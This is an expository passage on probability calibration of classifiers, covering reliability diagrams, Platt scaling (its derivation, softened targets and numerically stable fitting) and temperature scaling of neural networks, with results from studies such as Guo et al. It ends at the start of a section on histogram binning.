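In their classic 2005 study, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used ordinary ten-bin diagrams to measure the calibration error of ten classical learning methods on eight binary problems, including letter recognition, two medical tasks and data from a particle accelerator. Positive cases made up between 3% and 53% of the data, depending on the problem. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and used another 1,000 to fit calibration maps. The test sets ranged from 4,366 to 35,222 cases, large enough that chance had little effect on well-filled bins.

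They trained many versions of each method and plotted the one with the best calibration before or after repair, so the diagrams show what a method can do when someone tunes it well. The raw outputs fell into fairly clear patterns:

| Method | Reliability diagram before repair |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees | S-shape on seven of the eight problems |
| Boosted stumps (trees with a single test), support vector machines | S-shape |
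| Naive Bayes | Inverted S |
| Logistic regression, bagged trees, neural networks | Close to the diagonal |
| Random forests | Close to the diagonal on some problems, a weaker S on others |

The remaining two methods were single decision trees, whose probabilities varied too much from one training sample to another, and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Boosted trees showed the S-shape on every problem but one. On that problem, boosting overfitted so quickly that the best version stopped after four rounds, and the S-shape appeared there too with more rounds. The outputs of boosted trees crowded into the middle of the range, with few near 0 or 1, and this crowding was most extreme for boosted stumps. Naive Bayes put its outputs too close to 0 and 1, as we would expect from a method that counts overlapping evidence more than once.

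The good result for logistic regression doesn't contradict the theorem by Bai and colleagues. There were at most 200 features, and usually far fewer, for 4,000 cases, so the overconfidence it predicts could easily be too small to see in a ten-point diagram. The neural networks were also well calibrated, but they were small by later standards, and many of the larger networks that followed aren't well calibrated.

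The S-shape of support vector machines needs more care, because their raw scores are not probabilities and have no natural place on the horizontal axis. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana mention in a footnote that they first rescaled the scores to the range from 0 to 1:

(score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The two most extreme scores therefore determine the rescaled value of every other score. If the scores run from −2 to 2, a score of 1 becomes 0.75. One message with a score of −6 would change this to 0.88 and move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. If another message then scored 6, the score of 1 would become 0.58.

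This rescaling can create an S-shape on its own. If a classifier's scores are exactly the true log-odds and run from −4 to 4, a score of 2 becomes 0.75, although 88% of such cases are positive, and a score of −2 becomes 0.25, although only 12% are. The resulting diagram is S-shaped even though the logistic function would have given perfect probabilities. The diagram for support vector machines does show that the frequency of positives follows an S-shaped curve as the score rises, since stretching or shifting the horizontal axis doesn't remove the curve. But it doesn't show that these classifiers are underconfident in the way that a weather forecaster who never goes above 70% is.

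That shape suggests which kind of map could repair the scores. Before repair, the most accurate probabilities in the comparison came from random forests, bagged trees and neural networks. Afterward, they came from boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines. A calibration map can't reduce refinement error, so boosted trees and support vector machines must already have separated the classes well, and the scale of their outputs had made their probabilities inaccurate.

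## Platt scaling: fitting a logistic curve to the scores

The frequency of positives tends to follow an S-shaped curve as a support vector machine's score rises. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, which is also S-shaped, to the scores of labelled cases and uses it to convert scores into probabilities.

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, wanted probabilities without giving up the compactness of a support vector machine. A kernel classifier trained to maximise the likelihood of the labels does give probabilities, but every training case then contributes to every score. Platt instead trained an ordinary support vector machine and afterwards fitted a curve with two parameters, A and B:

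P(y = +1 | f) = 1/(1 + exp(A·f + B))

Here f is the score. A is normally negative, so the probability rises with the score. The log-odds are −A·f − B, so each extra point of score adds −A to them, and B shifts the curve left or right. The classifier and its support vectors don't change, and applying the curve adds almost no computation to each prediction.

The curve uses only the score, so two cases with the same score get the same probability. Lecture slides on the chapter *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, which share its title, describe an earlier method by Vapnik that also used a case's position along the boundary. Vapnik's method required solving a system of linear equations for every new case, which Platt's method avoids.

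### Why a logistic curve?

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message with score f is spam:

odds of spam = (π₊/π₋) · p(f | spam)/p(f | legitimate)

π₊ and π₋ are the shares of spam and legitimate mail, and the two densities describe how common the score f is within each class. The curve is exactly logistic if the logarithm of the density ratio is a straight line in f. At least two different assumptions lead to this result.

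One is that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, with means m₊ and m₋ and the same variance s². Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, work through the derivation. Because the variances are equal, the f² terms cancel:

log of the density ratio = [(f − m₋)² − (f − m₊)²]/(2s²) = ((m₊ − m₋)/s²) · (f − (m₊ + m₋)/2)

Adding the logarithm of the prior odds gives

A = −(m₊ − m₋)/s²

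B = (m₊² − m₋²)/(2s²) − log(π₊/π₋)

Suppose spam scores average 1, legitimate scores average −1, and both have a variance of 1. Then A = −2. If 38% of mail is spam, B = −log(0.38/0.62), or about 0.5. A score of zero, halfway between the means, is equally likely for spam and legitimate mail, so the probability of spam at that score is the base rate of 38%.

The other assumption is that the densities are exponential between the margins, where scores lie between −1 and 1. If the density of spam rises in proportion to exp(a·f) and that of legitimate mail falls in proportion to exp(−c·f), their ratio is proportional to exp((a + c)·f). The logarithm of this ratio is again a straight line in f, and A = −(a + c). With a = c = 1, the slope is the same as for the normal distributions above.

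Platt chose the logistic curve because the distributions of real scores looked far from normal and apparently exponential, according to the slides. Later writers often present normal distributions as the basis of the method. In *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, Arad and Rosset (2025) say that Platt was motivated by how well the curve fitted and that Kull and colleagues supplied the normal distributions later. But before Platt's chapter, Hastie and Tibshirani had already fitted two normal distributions with a common variance, and had fixed the curve so that a score of zero always meant 50%.

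Other researchers had let the two variances differ, which adds an f² term to the log-odds. Platt objected that the probability can then fall as the score rises. For example, if spam and legitimate mail are equally common, with mean scores of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the probability of spam peaks at about 80% for a score of 1.7 and falls to 34% for a score of 4. This happens because legitimate mail, whose scores are more spread out, is more common than spam at both extremes.

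That looks absurd for a spam filter, but a gentle bend may still improve the fit over the range where most scores lie. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) tests the squared term in 2,184 binary experiments, using the log-odds of each classifier's probabilities as the scores. The straight line lowered log loss by 0.0154 on average, and the version with the squared term lowered it by 0.0181.

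Fitting a logistic curve doesn't require either assumption about the densities, because only their ratio matters. Kull and colleagues point out that infinitely many pairs of distributions have the same ratio.

### Which scores to fit

Like any calibration map, the curve must be fitted to scores from cases outside the training set. Training a support vector machine pushes many of the training cases to a score of exactly 1 or −1, and new cases won't cluster there in the same way. The slides suggest setting aside 30% of the data or using three-fold cross-validation. They also mention leaving out one case at a time and retraining, which takes a lot of computation.

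Silva Filho and colleagues describe a version of three-way splitting that keeps all three classifiers, each with its own curve, and averages their probabilities. This uses all the data, but each prediction requires running three support vector machines instead of one.

### The likelihood and the softened targets

Given scores f₁ to fₙ, Platt chose the A and B that minimise

F(A, B) = −Σ [tᵢ·log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ)·log(1 − pᵢ)]

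where pᵢ is the curve's probability for case i and tᵢ is its target. If the targets are 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, F is the total log loss, and the method is ordinary logistic regression with the score as its only feature.

At the minimum, the differences tᵢ − pᵢ sum to zero, and so do the products fᵢ·(tᵢ − pᵢ). The first condition makes the average probability match the average target, and the second rules out a straight-line trend in the errors. The probabilities can still be wrong at some scores, for example too high in the middle and too low at both ends.

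Platt didn't use 1 and 0 as targets. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative cases, the targets are

t = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a positive case

t = 1/(N₋ + 2) for a negative case

With 3 positives and 7 negatives, the targets are 4/5 = 0.80 and 1/9 = 0.11.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Imagine new cases that resemble the N positive ones, and let q be the unknown probability that such a case is positive. If all values of q are equally likely beforehand, then after N positives and no exceptions their relative likelihood is q^N. The expected value of q is therefore

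∫ q·q^N dq / ∫ q^N dq = (N + 1)/(N + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Three positives in a row are weak evidence that the next similar case will be positive, so the target is only 0.80. After 300 in a row, it would be 0.997. The same argument applied to the negative cases gives their target.

The softened targets matter most when the calibration set is small and the scores separate the classes. Suppose the three positives all score 1 and the seven negatives all score −1. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve always fits better, so A has no finite best value. With the softened targets, the best curve passes through 0.80 at a score of 1 and 0.11 at −1, which gives A = −1.73 and B = 0.35. The targets don't cap the probabilities, so a new case that scores 2 gets 0.96.

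The softening slightly changes the average probability. In this example the targets add up to 3.18, although there are only three positives. The difference is always less than one case, so it is negligible in a large calibration set.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) note in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that many implementations leave this step out. Some writers use "logistic calibration" only for the version with targets of 1 and 0. With thousands of cases in both classes, the two versions usually give almost the same curve.

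### How the curve can change labels

Take the mail filter with A = −2 and B = 0.5. Its curve gives these probabilities:

| Score f | A·f + B | Probability of spam | Label from the sign rule | More likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 0.08 | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 | None | Legitimate |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.48 | Spam | Legitimate |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | Spam | Neither |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.82 | Spam | Spam |
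| 2 | −3.5 | 0.97 | Spam | Spam |

The probability is one half where A·f + B = 0, which is at a score of −B/A, or 0.25 in this example. The sign rule labels messages scoring between 0 and 0.25 as spam, but according to the curve they are more likely to be legitimate. The curve always rises, so the ranking stays the same. If B were zero, the probability would be one half at a score of zero and no label would change, as with temperature scaling.

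If the scores follow the normal distributions described earlier, about 6% of messages fall between 0 and 0.25. Relabelling them as legitimate lowers the error rate from 15.9% to 15.2%. The gain is small because 44% of these messages are spam, and relabelling those introduces new errors. With a small calibration set, the estimate of B could also be wrong enough to move the even-odds point in the wrong direction.

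A user who wants to block messages only when the probability of spam is above 0.8 can solve the equation for the score. The log-odds must exceed log 4, or 1.39, so the threshold is (1.39 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.94.

### What Platt's experiments found

Platt compared a support vector machine plus its fitted curve with a kernel classifier trained directly by penalised likelihood. He measured error rates and the likelihood of the labels on three data sets typical of data mining. The two methods gave probabilities of comparable quality, and the support vector machine kept its sparseness.

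According to the slides, adding the curve often lowered the support vector machine's error rate as well. The slides report that when both kinds of error were equally serious, the threshold in the experiments was a score of −0.17 instead of the usual 0. Cases scoring between −0.17 and 0 were therefore more likely to be positive than negative, which is the opposite of the shift in the mail example.

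Platt scaling did less well in Rüping's larger comparison, which used 11 data sets. With curved boundaries, kernel logistic regression had significantly lower log loss than Platt scaling on six data sets and significantly higher log loss on none. With linear boundaries, logistic regression did better on four data sets and Platt scaling on two. The average difference with curved boundaries was small, though, so someone who needs a sparse classifier may accept Platt scaling's higher loss.

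### A more reliable way to compute the fit

Platt's chapter included pseudo-code for finding A and B, but it had faults that other programmers could copy. In 2007, Lin and colleagues published a corrected algorithm.

They first proved that F is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. The proof looks at the matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how the function curves:

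| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Σ fᵢ²·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | Σ fᵢ·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
| B | Σ fᵢ·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |

Both diagonal entries are at least zero, and so is the determinant, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. F therefore doesn't curve downwards in any direction. The determinant is zero only if every case has the same score. Then many combinations of A and B fit equally well, because the data contain no information about how the probability changes with the score.

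Platt minimized F with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, originally designed for least-squares problems. The method tries a step and shortens the next one if F doesn't fall. Lin and colleagues knew of no proof that Platt's simple rule for adjusting the steps always leads to the minimum.

Lin and colleagues replaced Platt's algorithm with Newton's method, which approximates F by a quadratic function at the current point and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. The jump can overshoot, so if F hasn't fallen enough, the algorithm tries half the step, then a quarter, and so on. It also adds 10⁻¹² to the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives so that it can still calculate a step when all the scores are equal. They proved that this procedure converges to a minimum.

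The search starts from A = 0 and B = log((N₋ + 1)/(N₊ + 1)), which gives every case the same probability. With 3 positives and 7 negatives, that probability is one third, close to the base rate of 30%.

Platt's pseudo-code also has a bug. One loop stores the current case's target in a variable t, and a later loop computes F without updating t, so every case gets the target of the last one. If the last message in the list is legitimate, the program evaluates F as if all the mail were legitimate, and it can accept or reject steps for the wrong reason.

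Rounding also causes errors. Suppose A = −64, B = 0 and the score f is 1. The probability p is so close to 1 that a computer working in double precision stores it as exactly 1. The computer then calculates 1 − p as 0, although the true value is about 10⁻²⁸. Platt's pseudo-code replaced the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, with −200, but the correct value of log(1 − p) here is −64. When A·f + B is large and positive, its exponential can exceed the largest number the computer can store.

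The remedy is to rewrite each case's loss so that 1 − p doesn't appear. With z = A·f + B, there are two equivalent forms:

t·z + log(1 + exp(−z)) if z is zero or more

(t − 1)·z + log(1 + exp(z)) if z is negative

The program chooses the form whose exponential is at most 1, so it can't overflow.

Lin and colleagues fixed the bug in Platt's version and then compared the two algorithms on the sonar and shuttle data sets. For each data set they trained support vector machines with 110 different settings and fitted a curve to each set of scores. The table gives the averages:

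| Data set | Algorithm | Overflow errors | Iterations | Final F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Platt's | 0 | 5.77 | 107.78 |
| Sonar | Newton's method | 0 | 5.56 | 107.78 |
| Shuttle | Platt's | 589.30 | 8.00 | 158.62 |
| Shuttle | Newton's method | 0 | 6.66 | 157.83 |

The choice of algorithm made no difference on the sonar data. On the shuttle data, Platt's version ran into hundreds of overflow errors per fit, and its final loss was on average 0.5% higher than the corrected algorithm's, though some fits were much worse. LIBSVM, a widely used library for support vector machines, has included the corrected algorithm since version 2.6.

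### Probabilities as input

Platt designed the curve for scores that can be any real number, but people often apply it to classifiers whose outputs are already probabilities. If they use the probability s as the score, the curve will change some probabilities even when all of them were correct, because no choice of A and B makes 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)) equal s for every s.

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and its probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With unlimited data, the best logistic curve has A = −5.2 and B = 2.6:

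| Correct probability | After fitting on probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 |

The logistic curve pushes moderate probabilities too far toward 0 or 1 and leaves extreme ones too close to 0.5. For example, it gives an event with a true chance of 2% a probability of almost 8%.

Kull and colleagues saw similar damage in practice when they fitted logistic curves to AdaBoost's probabilities on 41 data sets. The curves lowered log loss on 27 data sets and raised it on 14. On the sonar data, log loss fell from 0.94 to 0.44, but on a set of satellite measurements it rose from 0.041 to 0.053.

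Converting the probabilities to log-odds before fitting avoids this problem. The map becomes σ(a·log(s/(1 − s)) + b), which leaves every probability unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) fits the curve on log-odds for this reason. The map also includes the earlier correction for naive Bayes, in which a is 1/k if the classes are equally common and every piece of evidence counts k times.

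Log-odds are also the right input for a good classifier whose training data left out many cases of the common class. The spam filter was trained on mail that was half spam, but only 10% of real mail is spam, so its odds had to be divided by 9. With log-odds as the input, a = 1 and b = −log 9 make that correction. Phelps and colleagues prove that a logistic curve fitted on the probabilities can't make this correction. Such a curve usually still improves the probabilities, because they were much too high, but the improvement makes the remaining error easy to miss.

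However, Phelps and colleagues also prove that the original outputs, rather than their log-odds, are the right input if the true probability is a logistic function of those outputs. This can happen when a classifier's outputs crowd towards 0.5. It also applies to support vector scores that have only been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, provided that a logistic curve fitted the original scores. To choose between the two inputs, a user can plot the log-odds of the observed frequencies against each and pick the one that gives the straighter line.

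### Distortions with another shape

Sometimes no such conversion gives a straight line. Some recipients really play the lottery, so some messages full of "winner" and "free" are legitimate. If one in ten of these is legitimate however high it scores, the frequency of spam levels off at 90%. A logistic curve that rises with the score must keep rising towards 100%, so it will be overconfident at the highest scores. More calibration data would not fix this, because the fitted curve would still be logistic. Phelps and colleagues suggest replacing the straight line in the log-odds with a flexible smooth function, which can level off if there are enough data to show where.

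Fitting the curve to the scores of the classifier's own training examples also distorts it, and the softened targets hardly prevent this. Suppose a very flexible support vector machine gives 300 training spam messages a score of 1 and 700 legitimate ones a score of −1. The fitted curve then gives a new message with a score of 1 a 99.7% chance of being spam, even if only 80% of new messages with that score are spam. The softening corrects only for a small number of examples, while this distortion arises because training pushed the two classes' scores apart.

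Logistic regression is overconfident when there are many features relative to the number of training cases. Platt scaling can still work in this setting when it is fitted to scores from held-out cases. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) identifies conditions under which the probabilities from Platt scaling become calibrated as the held-out set grows.

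## Temperature scaling and the confidence of neural networks

Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset. Temperature scaling fits only the slope. It divides the classifier's log-odds s by one positive number T, the temperature, and then applies the logistic function:

p = σ(s/T)

With T = 2, log-odds of 4 become 2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Any T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and any T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Because T is positive, dividing by it can't change the sign of a score or the order of two scores, so the labels and ranking stay the same.

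With several classes, temperature scaling divides all the class scores, called logits, by the same T before applying the softmax function. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays the same, but it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence, as it did for the two invented images earlier. As T grows, the probabilities of all K classes approach 1/K, and as T shrinks towards zero, the top class's probability approaches 1.

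A user who can see only the probabilities can still apply temperature scaling. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has exactly the same effect. With T = 2 and two classes, this takes the square root of the odds, so nine to one becomes three to one.

### Fitting the temperature

The usual choice of T is the one that gives the lowest log loss on a calibration set. Suppose a mail filter gives every message log-odds of either 4 or −4, and 88% of its labels are right. The best temperature is then 2, because σ(4/2) ≈ 0.88. Real scores vary, so a computer has to search for T. The search is easy because the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any minimum it finds is the lowest. Most software searches over T itself, where the function isn't convex, and Berta and colleagues found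 that this search sometimes settled on a slightly worse value. They instead find where the slope is zero by repeatedly halving an interval for 1/T.

At the best T, the sum of s·(y − p) over all cases is zero, where s is the score, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Without an offset, however, the average predicted probability may not match the share of positives.

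Minimising log loss a second time helps even though most networks have already minimised it in training. Mattei and Loureiro point out that training fits a very large number of weights and can overfit, whereas fitting one number, the temperature, to fresh cases is unlikely to.

Temperature scaling can still fail if the calibration set contains no mistakes. A filter that is right 88% of the time labels 20 messages without an error about 8% of the time. When that happens, lowering T always lowers the log loss, so the search drives T towards zero and the filter gives every message a confidence close to 100%. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to forbid values of T below 1, so that the method can never raise confidence. The other is to add a mild penalty, similar to Platt's softened targets.

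They also trace the idea to Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter model to test whether probabilities were calibrated. If the best 1/T was above 1, Cox concluded that the probabilities followed the right pattern but did not vary enough.

### What one number can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling can correct a classifier's scores with a single number, T, when every score is wrong by the same factor. This happens when someone doubles the classifier's weights, or when training keeps making them larger without changing their direction much. In the model with two normally distributed classes, a classifier with a confidence level of 4 and an expertise level of 2 has scores twice as large as they should be. Berta and colleagues prove that dividing the scores by the ratio of the two levels, here T = 2, removes all the calibration error.

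Their proof requires equally common classes centred on opposite sides of zero. Otherwise the correction also needs an offset, because temperature scaling always leaves log-odds of zero at a probability of 0.5. For example, the filter trained on mail that was half spam now sorts mail that is 10% spam. A message with log-odds of zero should therefore get a probability of 0.1, which no temperature can produce.

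Temperature scaling also fails when a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about the other. Suppose half the messages have log-odds of 2 and half have −2:

| Log-odds | Original probability | True frequency of spam | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The upper row needs T = 2 and the lower row needs T = 0.5. The value fitted to both, about 1.12, barely helps the upper row and makes the lower one worse. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) distinguishes overconfidence and underconfidence from a bias towards one class, which makes the probabilities consistently too high or too low. A reliability diagram for the positive class shows which problem a classifier has, but a plot of accuracy against confidence can hide it.

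### The networks of 2017

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling popular. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that small neural networks were well calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that the much larger networks that had replaced them were not.

Their main illustration compares two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs from 100 classes. LeNet, a 5-layer design from the 1990s, mislabelled 45% of the test images. A 110-layer ResNet, a newer design that makes very deep networks trainable, mislabelled 28%. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the ResNet's was much too high. The ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

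To look for causes, Guo and colleagues changed one feature of a network at a time:

- Making a ResNet deeper or wider lowered its error rate but raised its ECE substantially.
- Batch normalisation, which keeps the values passing between layers in a stable range during training, slightly improved the accuracy of a 6-layer network but worsened its calibration.
- Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worsened calibration. Increasing it went on improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy.

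They don't claim to have proved causation, but their explanation is similar to what happened to the toy filter with a single weight. Once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. A larger network reaches that point more easily, and weight decay keeps the scores smaller.

The training record of another 110-layer ResNet supports this. Halfway through training, the network began to overfit its probabilities, and its log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

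Guo and colleagues then tried to repair 19 combinations of network and data set, including photographs of birds and cars, news articles and film reviews. They compared temperature scaling with two richer maps. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones. The table shows a selection of their results, with ECE measured on the predicted class in 15 bins:

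| Data and network | Error rate | ECE before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet with 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.09% | 13.24% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet with 50 layers | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.0% | 21.13% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet with 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | Did not converge |
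| Articles in 20 categories, averaging network | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.1% |
| Film reviews, two classes, recurrent network | 11.81% | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.84% |
| Reuters articles, averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% |

Matrix scaling did badly because it overfitted. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and the CIFAR-100 calibration set had only 5,000 images. It also raised the large ResNet's error rate from 28% to 39%. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it was close to temperature scaling. This suggests that most of the calibration error in these networks was an error of scale.

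Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on images, which slightly overstates their results. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments, and in the other five its ECE was at most about 0.6 percentage points higher than the best method's. It wasn't the best in any of the four text experiments.

Temperature scaling lowered the log loss in all 19 experiments. For the large ResNet on CIFAR-100, the loss fell from 1.50 to 1.04. A lower ECE alone would be weak evidence that the confidence scores had improved, because giving every case the same confidence can also lower ECE.

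Later work showed that simpler maps are not always better. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that matrix scaling with a carefully designed penalty on its parameters clearly outperformed temperature scaling in image classification with several classes. Without a suitable penalty, matrix scaling was hardly better than temperature scaling, despite having many more parameters.

### Are newer networks still overconfident?

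Older designs have remained overconfident in later tests. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) measured an ECE of 0.20 on CIFAR-100 for VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.04.

By then, newer designs already seemed to behave differently. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) examined 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On ImageNet, some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. These included MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, neither of which uses convolutions. The Vision Transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

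Larger members of a family still tended to have slightly higher calibration errors, as Guo and colleagues had found, but they were also more accurate. At the same accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets trained on large data sets. Changing the size of a BiT network couldn't eliminate this difference.

Minderer and colleagues also used temperature scaling to study how networks are miscalibrated. Two networks can have the same ECE even if one has a simple scale error and the other has a more complicated error. Fitting a temperature to each network removes the scale error and shows how much error remains. After this correction, the newest families were still better calibrated than the older ones, and the differences between families became clearer.

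The correction also let them test whether more training data explained the differences. They compared BiT networks first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. For one of the smaller networks, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. They suspect that the network's design matters more than its size or the amount of data, but present this as speculation.

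A few years later, the direction of the error had reversed in some networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

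ConvNeXt had by far the larger error at first, but it was mostly an error of scale, so a single temperature removed most of it. ConvNeXt was underconfident, and correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1. Following the advice to forbid such values would have prevented the method from helping ConvNeXt.

Hekler and colleagues list the design, the earlier training data and the methods used to prevent overfitting as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they didn't test them. One such method is Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with labels blended to match, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. The network learns to avoid extreme probabilities as a result. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) found that networks on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR-100, became increasingly underconfident as the blending grew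 stronger.

The pattern on ImageNet didn't hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the networks on ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The convolutional networks, including the old ResNet, were then more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. Temperature scaling and a close variant improved calibration most reliably, but they helped much less on the other three data sets than on the skin lesions.

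Some recent networks still produce very high confidence scores. In *ADS-C* (2026), networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had a median top probability above 0.99999. The paper treats this as overconfidence, but the median alone can't establish that, because the networks might have made almost no errors on the half of the images with the highest scores.

Classifiers for tabular data often need little correction. In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues estimated the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency for 176 binary classifiers, about a quarter of them neural networks. The median gap was only 1.2 percentage points. In *CalArena*, leaving such classifiers uncalibrated gave a better Brier score than about half of the calibration methods did. For image networks, it beat fewer than a fifth of the methods.

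Among current neural networks, those trained from scratch on small image collections are often overconfident, some of the strongest ImageNet networks are underconfident, and many classifiers of tabular data are close to calibrated. A user should therefore fit the temperature on labelled cases without assuming that it will be above 1.

### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

If a temperature can correct the scale after training, training doesn't need to get the scale right. Berta and colleagues build on this in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Users commonly stop training when the log loss on held-out cases is lowest. But log loss combines calibration error with refinement error, and the two needn't reach their lowest points at the same time. Here are two possible stopping points with invented numbers, where refinement error includes the irreducible noise:

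| Training rounds | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss | Log loss after a perfect repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Under the usual rule, training stops after 50 rounds, although the network from round 200 is better once calibrated. Berta and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature after every round and keeping the network with the lowest held-out log loss after temperature scaling.

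This works because temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged. Refinement error depends on which cases share a score and how often each such group is positive. With two classes, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing map, so two cases share a score after scaling exactly when they shared one before. Each group's score may change, but its members and its frequency of positives stay the same. With more classes, refinement error is also unchanged if we keep all the probabilities and not just the largest, because we can then undo the scaling.

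A calibration map with flat stretches can give the same probability to groups that the original scores separated. If it gives 0.8 both to messages that are spam 70% of the time and to messages that are spam 90% of the time, the new probabilities no longer distinguish the two groups.

Berta and colleagues tested their stopping rule on two kinds of image network and three data sets, with ten training runs for each combination. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping lowered the test log loss considerably, and their rule lowered it further. Stopping at the highest held-out accuracy, which also ignores the scale of the scores, gave less consistent results. Their rule also helped on most of the 65 larger tabular data sets they tried, but results on small or easy ones were noisy.

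### Fitting a temperature without seeing the scores

Some online services return a label but hide the score behind it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how to fit a temperature for such a service's binary classifier if the user can choose a threshold u and learn whether the hidden probability p is at least u. Some services allow this by letting users add a constant to the score of one answer, which moves the threshold.

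Plaud and colleagues ask only one question per case, whether p is below a threshold u, although a user could find p almost exactly by asking about many thresholds for the same case. For a spam message, the log loss −log p is the area under the curve 1/u between p and 1. The user can therefore draw u at random between 0 and 1, record a penalty of 1/u if p is below u, and record nothing otherwise. If p = 0.5, half the draws give no penalty and the rest give one between 1 and 2. The average penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. For legitimate mail, the user records 1/(1 − u) if p is at least u, and nothing otherwise.

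Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, so if p is below u, the rescaled p is also below the rescaled u. The user can therefore estimate the log loss at any temperature T from the same answers.

The simplest version of this estimate may lead to a temperature that is far too high. As T grows without limit, every probability approaches 0.5 and the true log loss approaches log 2, or 0.69, but the loss estimated from any finite set of answers falls to zero. Plaud and colleagues avoid this by estimating only how much the loss differs from log 2. A question then affects the estimate only if its threshold lies between 0.5 and the hidden probability. They also draw more thresholds near 0 and 1, because confident mistakes otherwise make the estimate very noisy.

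Plaud and colleagues tried the method on four language models answering two-choice questions, using 1,024 calibration questions from each of two collections. On average, it achieved over 98% of the improvement in log loss that ordinary temperature scaling did with full access to the probabilities. When each probability was reconstructed first, it took five or six questions per case to do about as well. The researchers haven't proved that the fitted temperature approaches the best one as the calibration set grows.

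## Binning, isotonic regression and other maps compared

Platt scaling and temperature scaling both assume that a logistic curve links the score to the frequency of positives. Other maps relax or drop this assumption but usually need more data, and two large comparisons from 2026 suggest that the added flexibility is often not worth the extra data.

### Histogram binning

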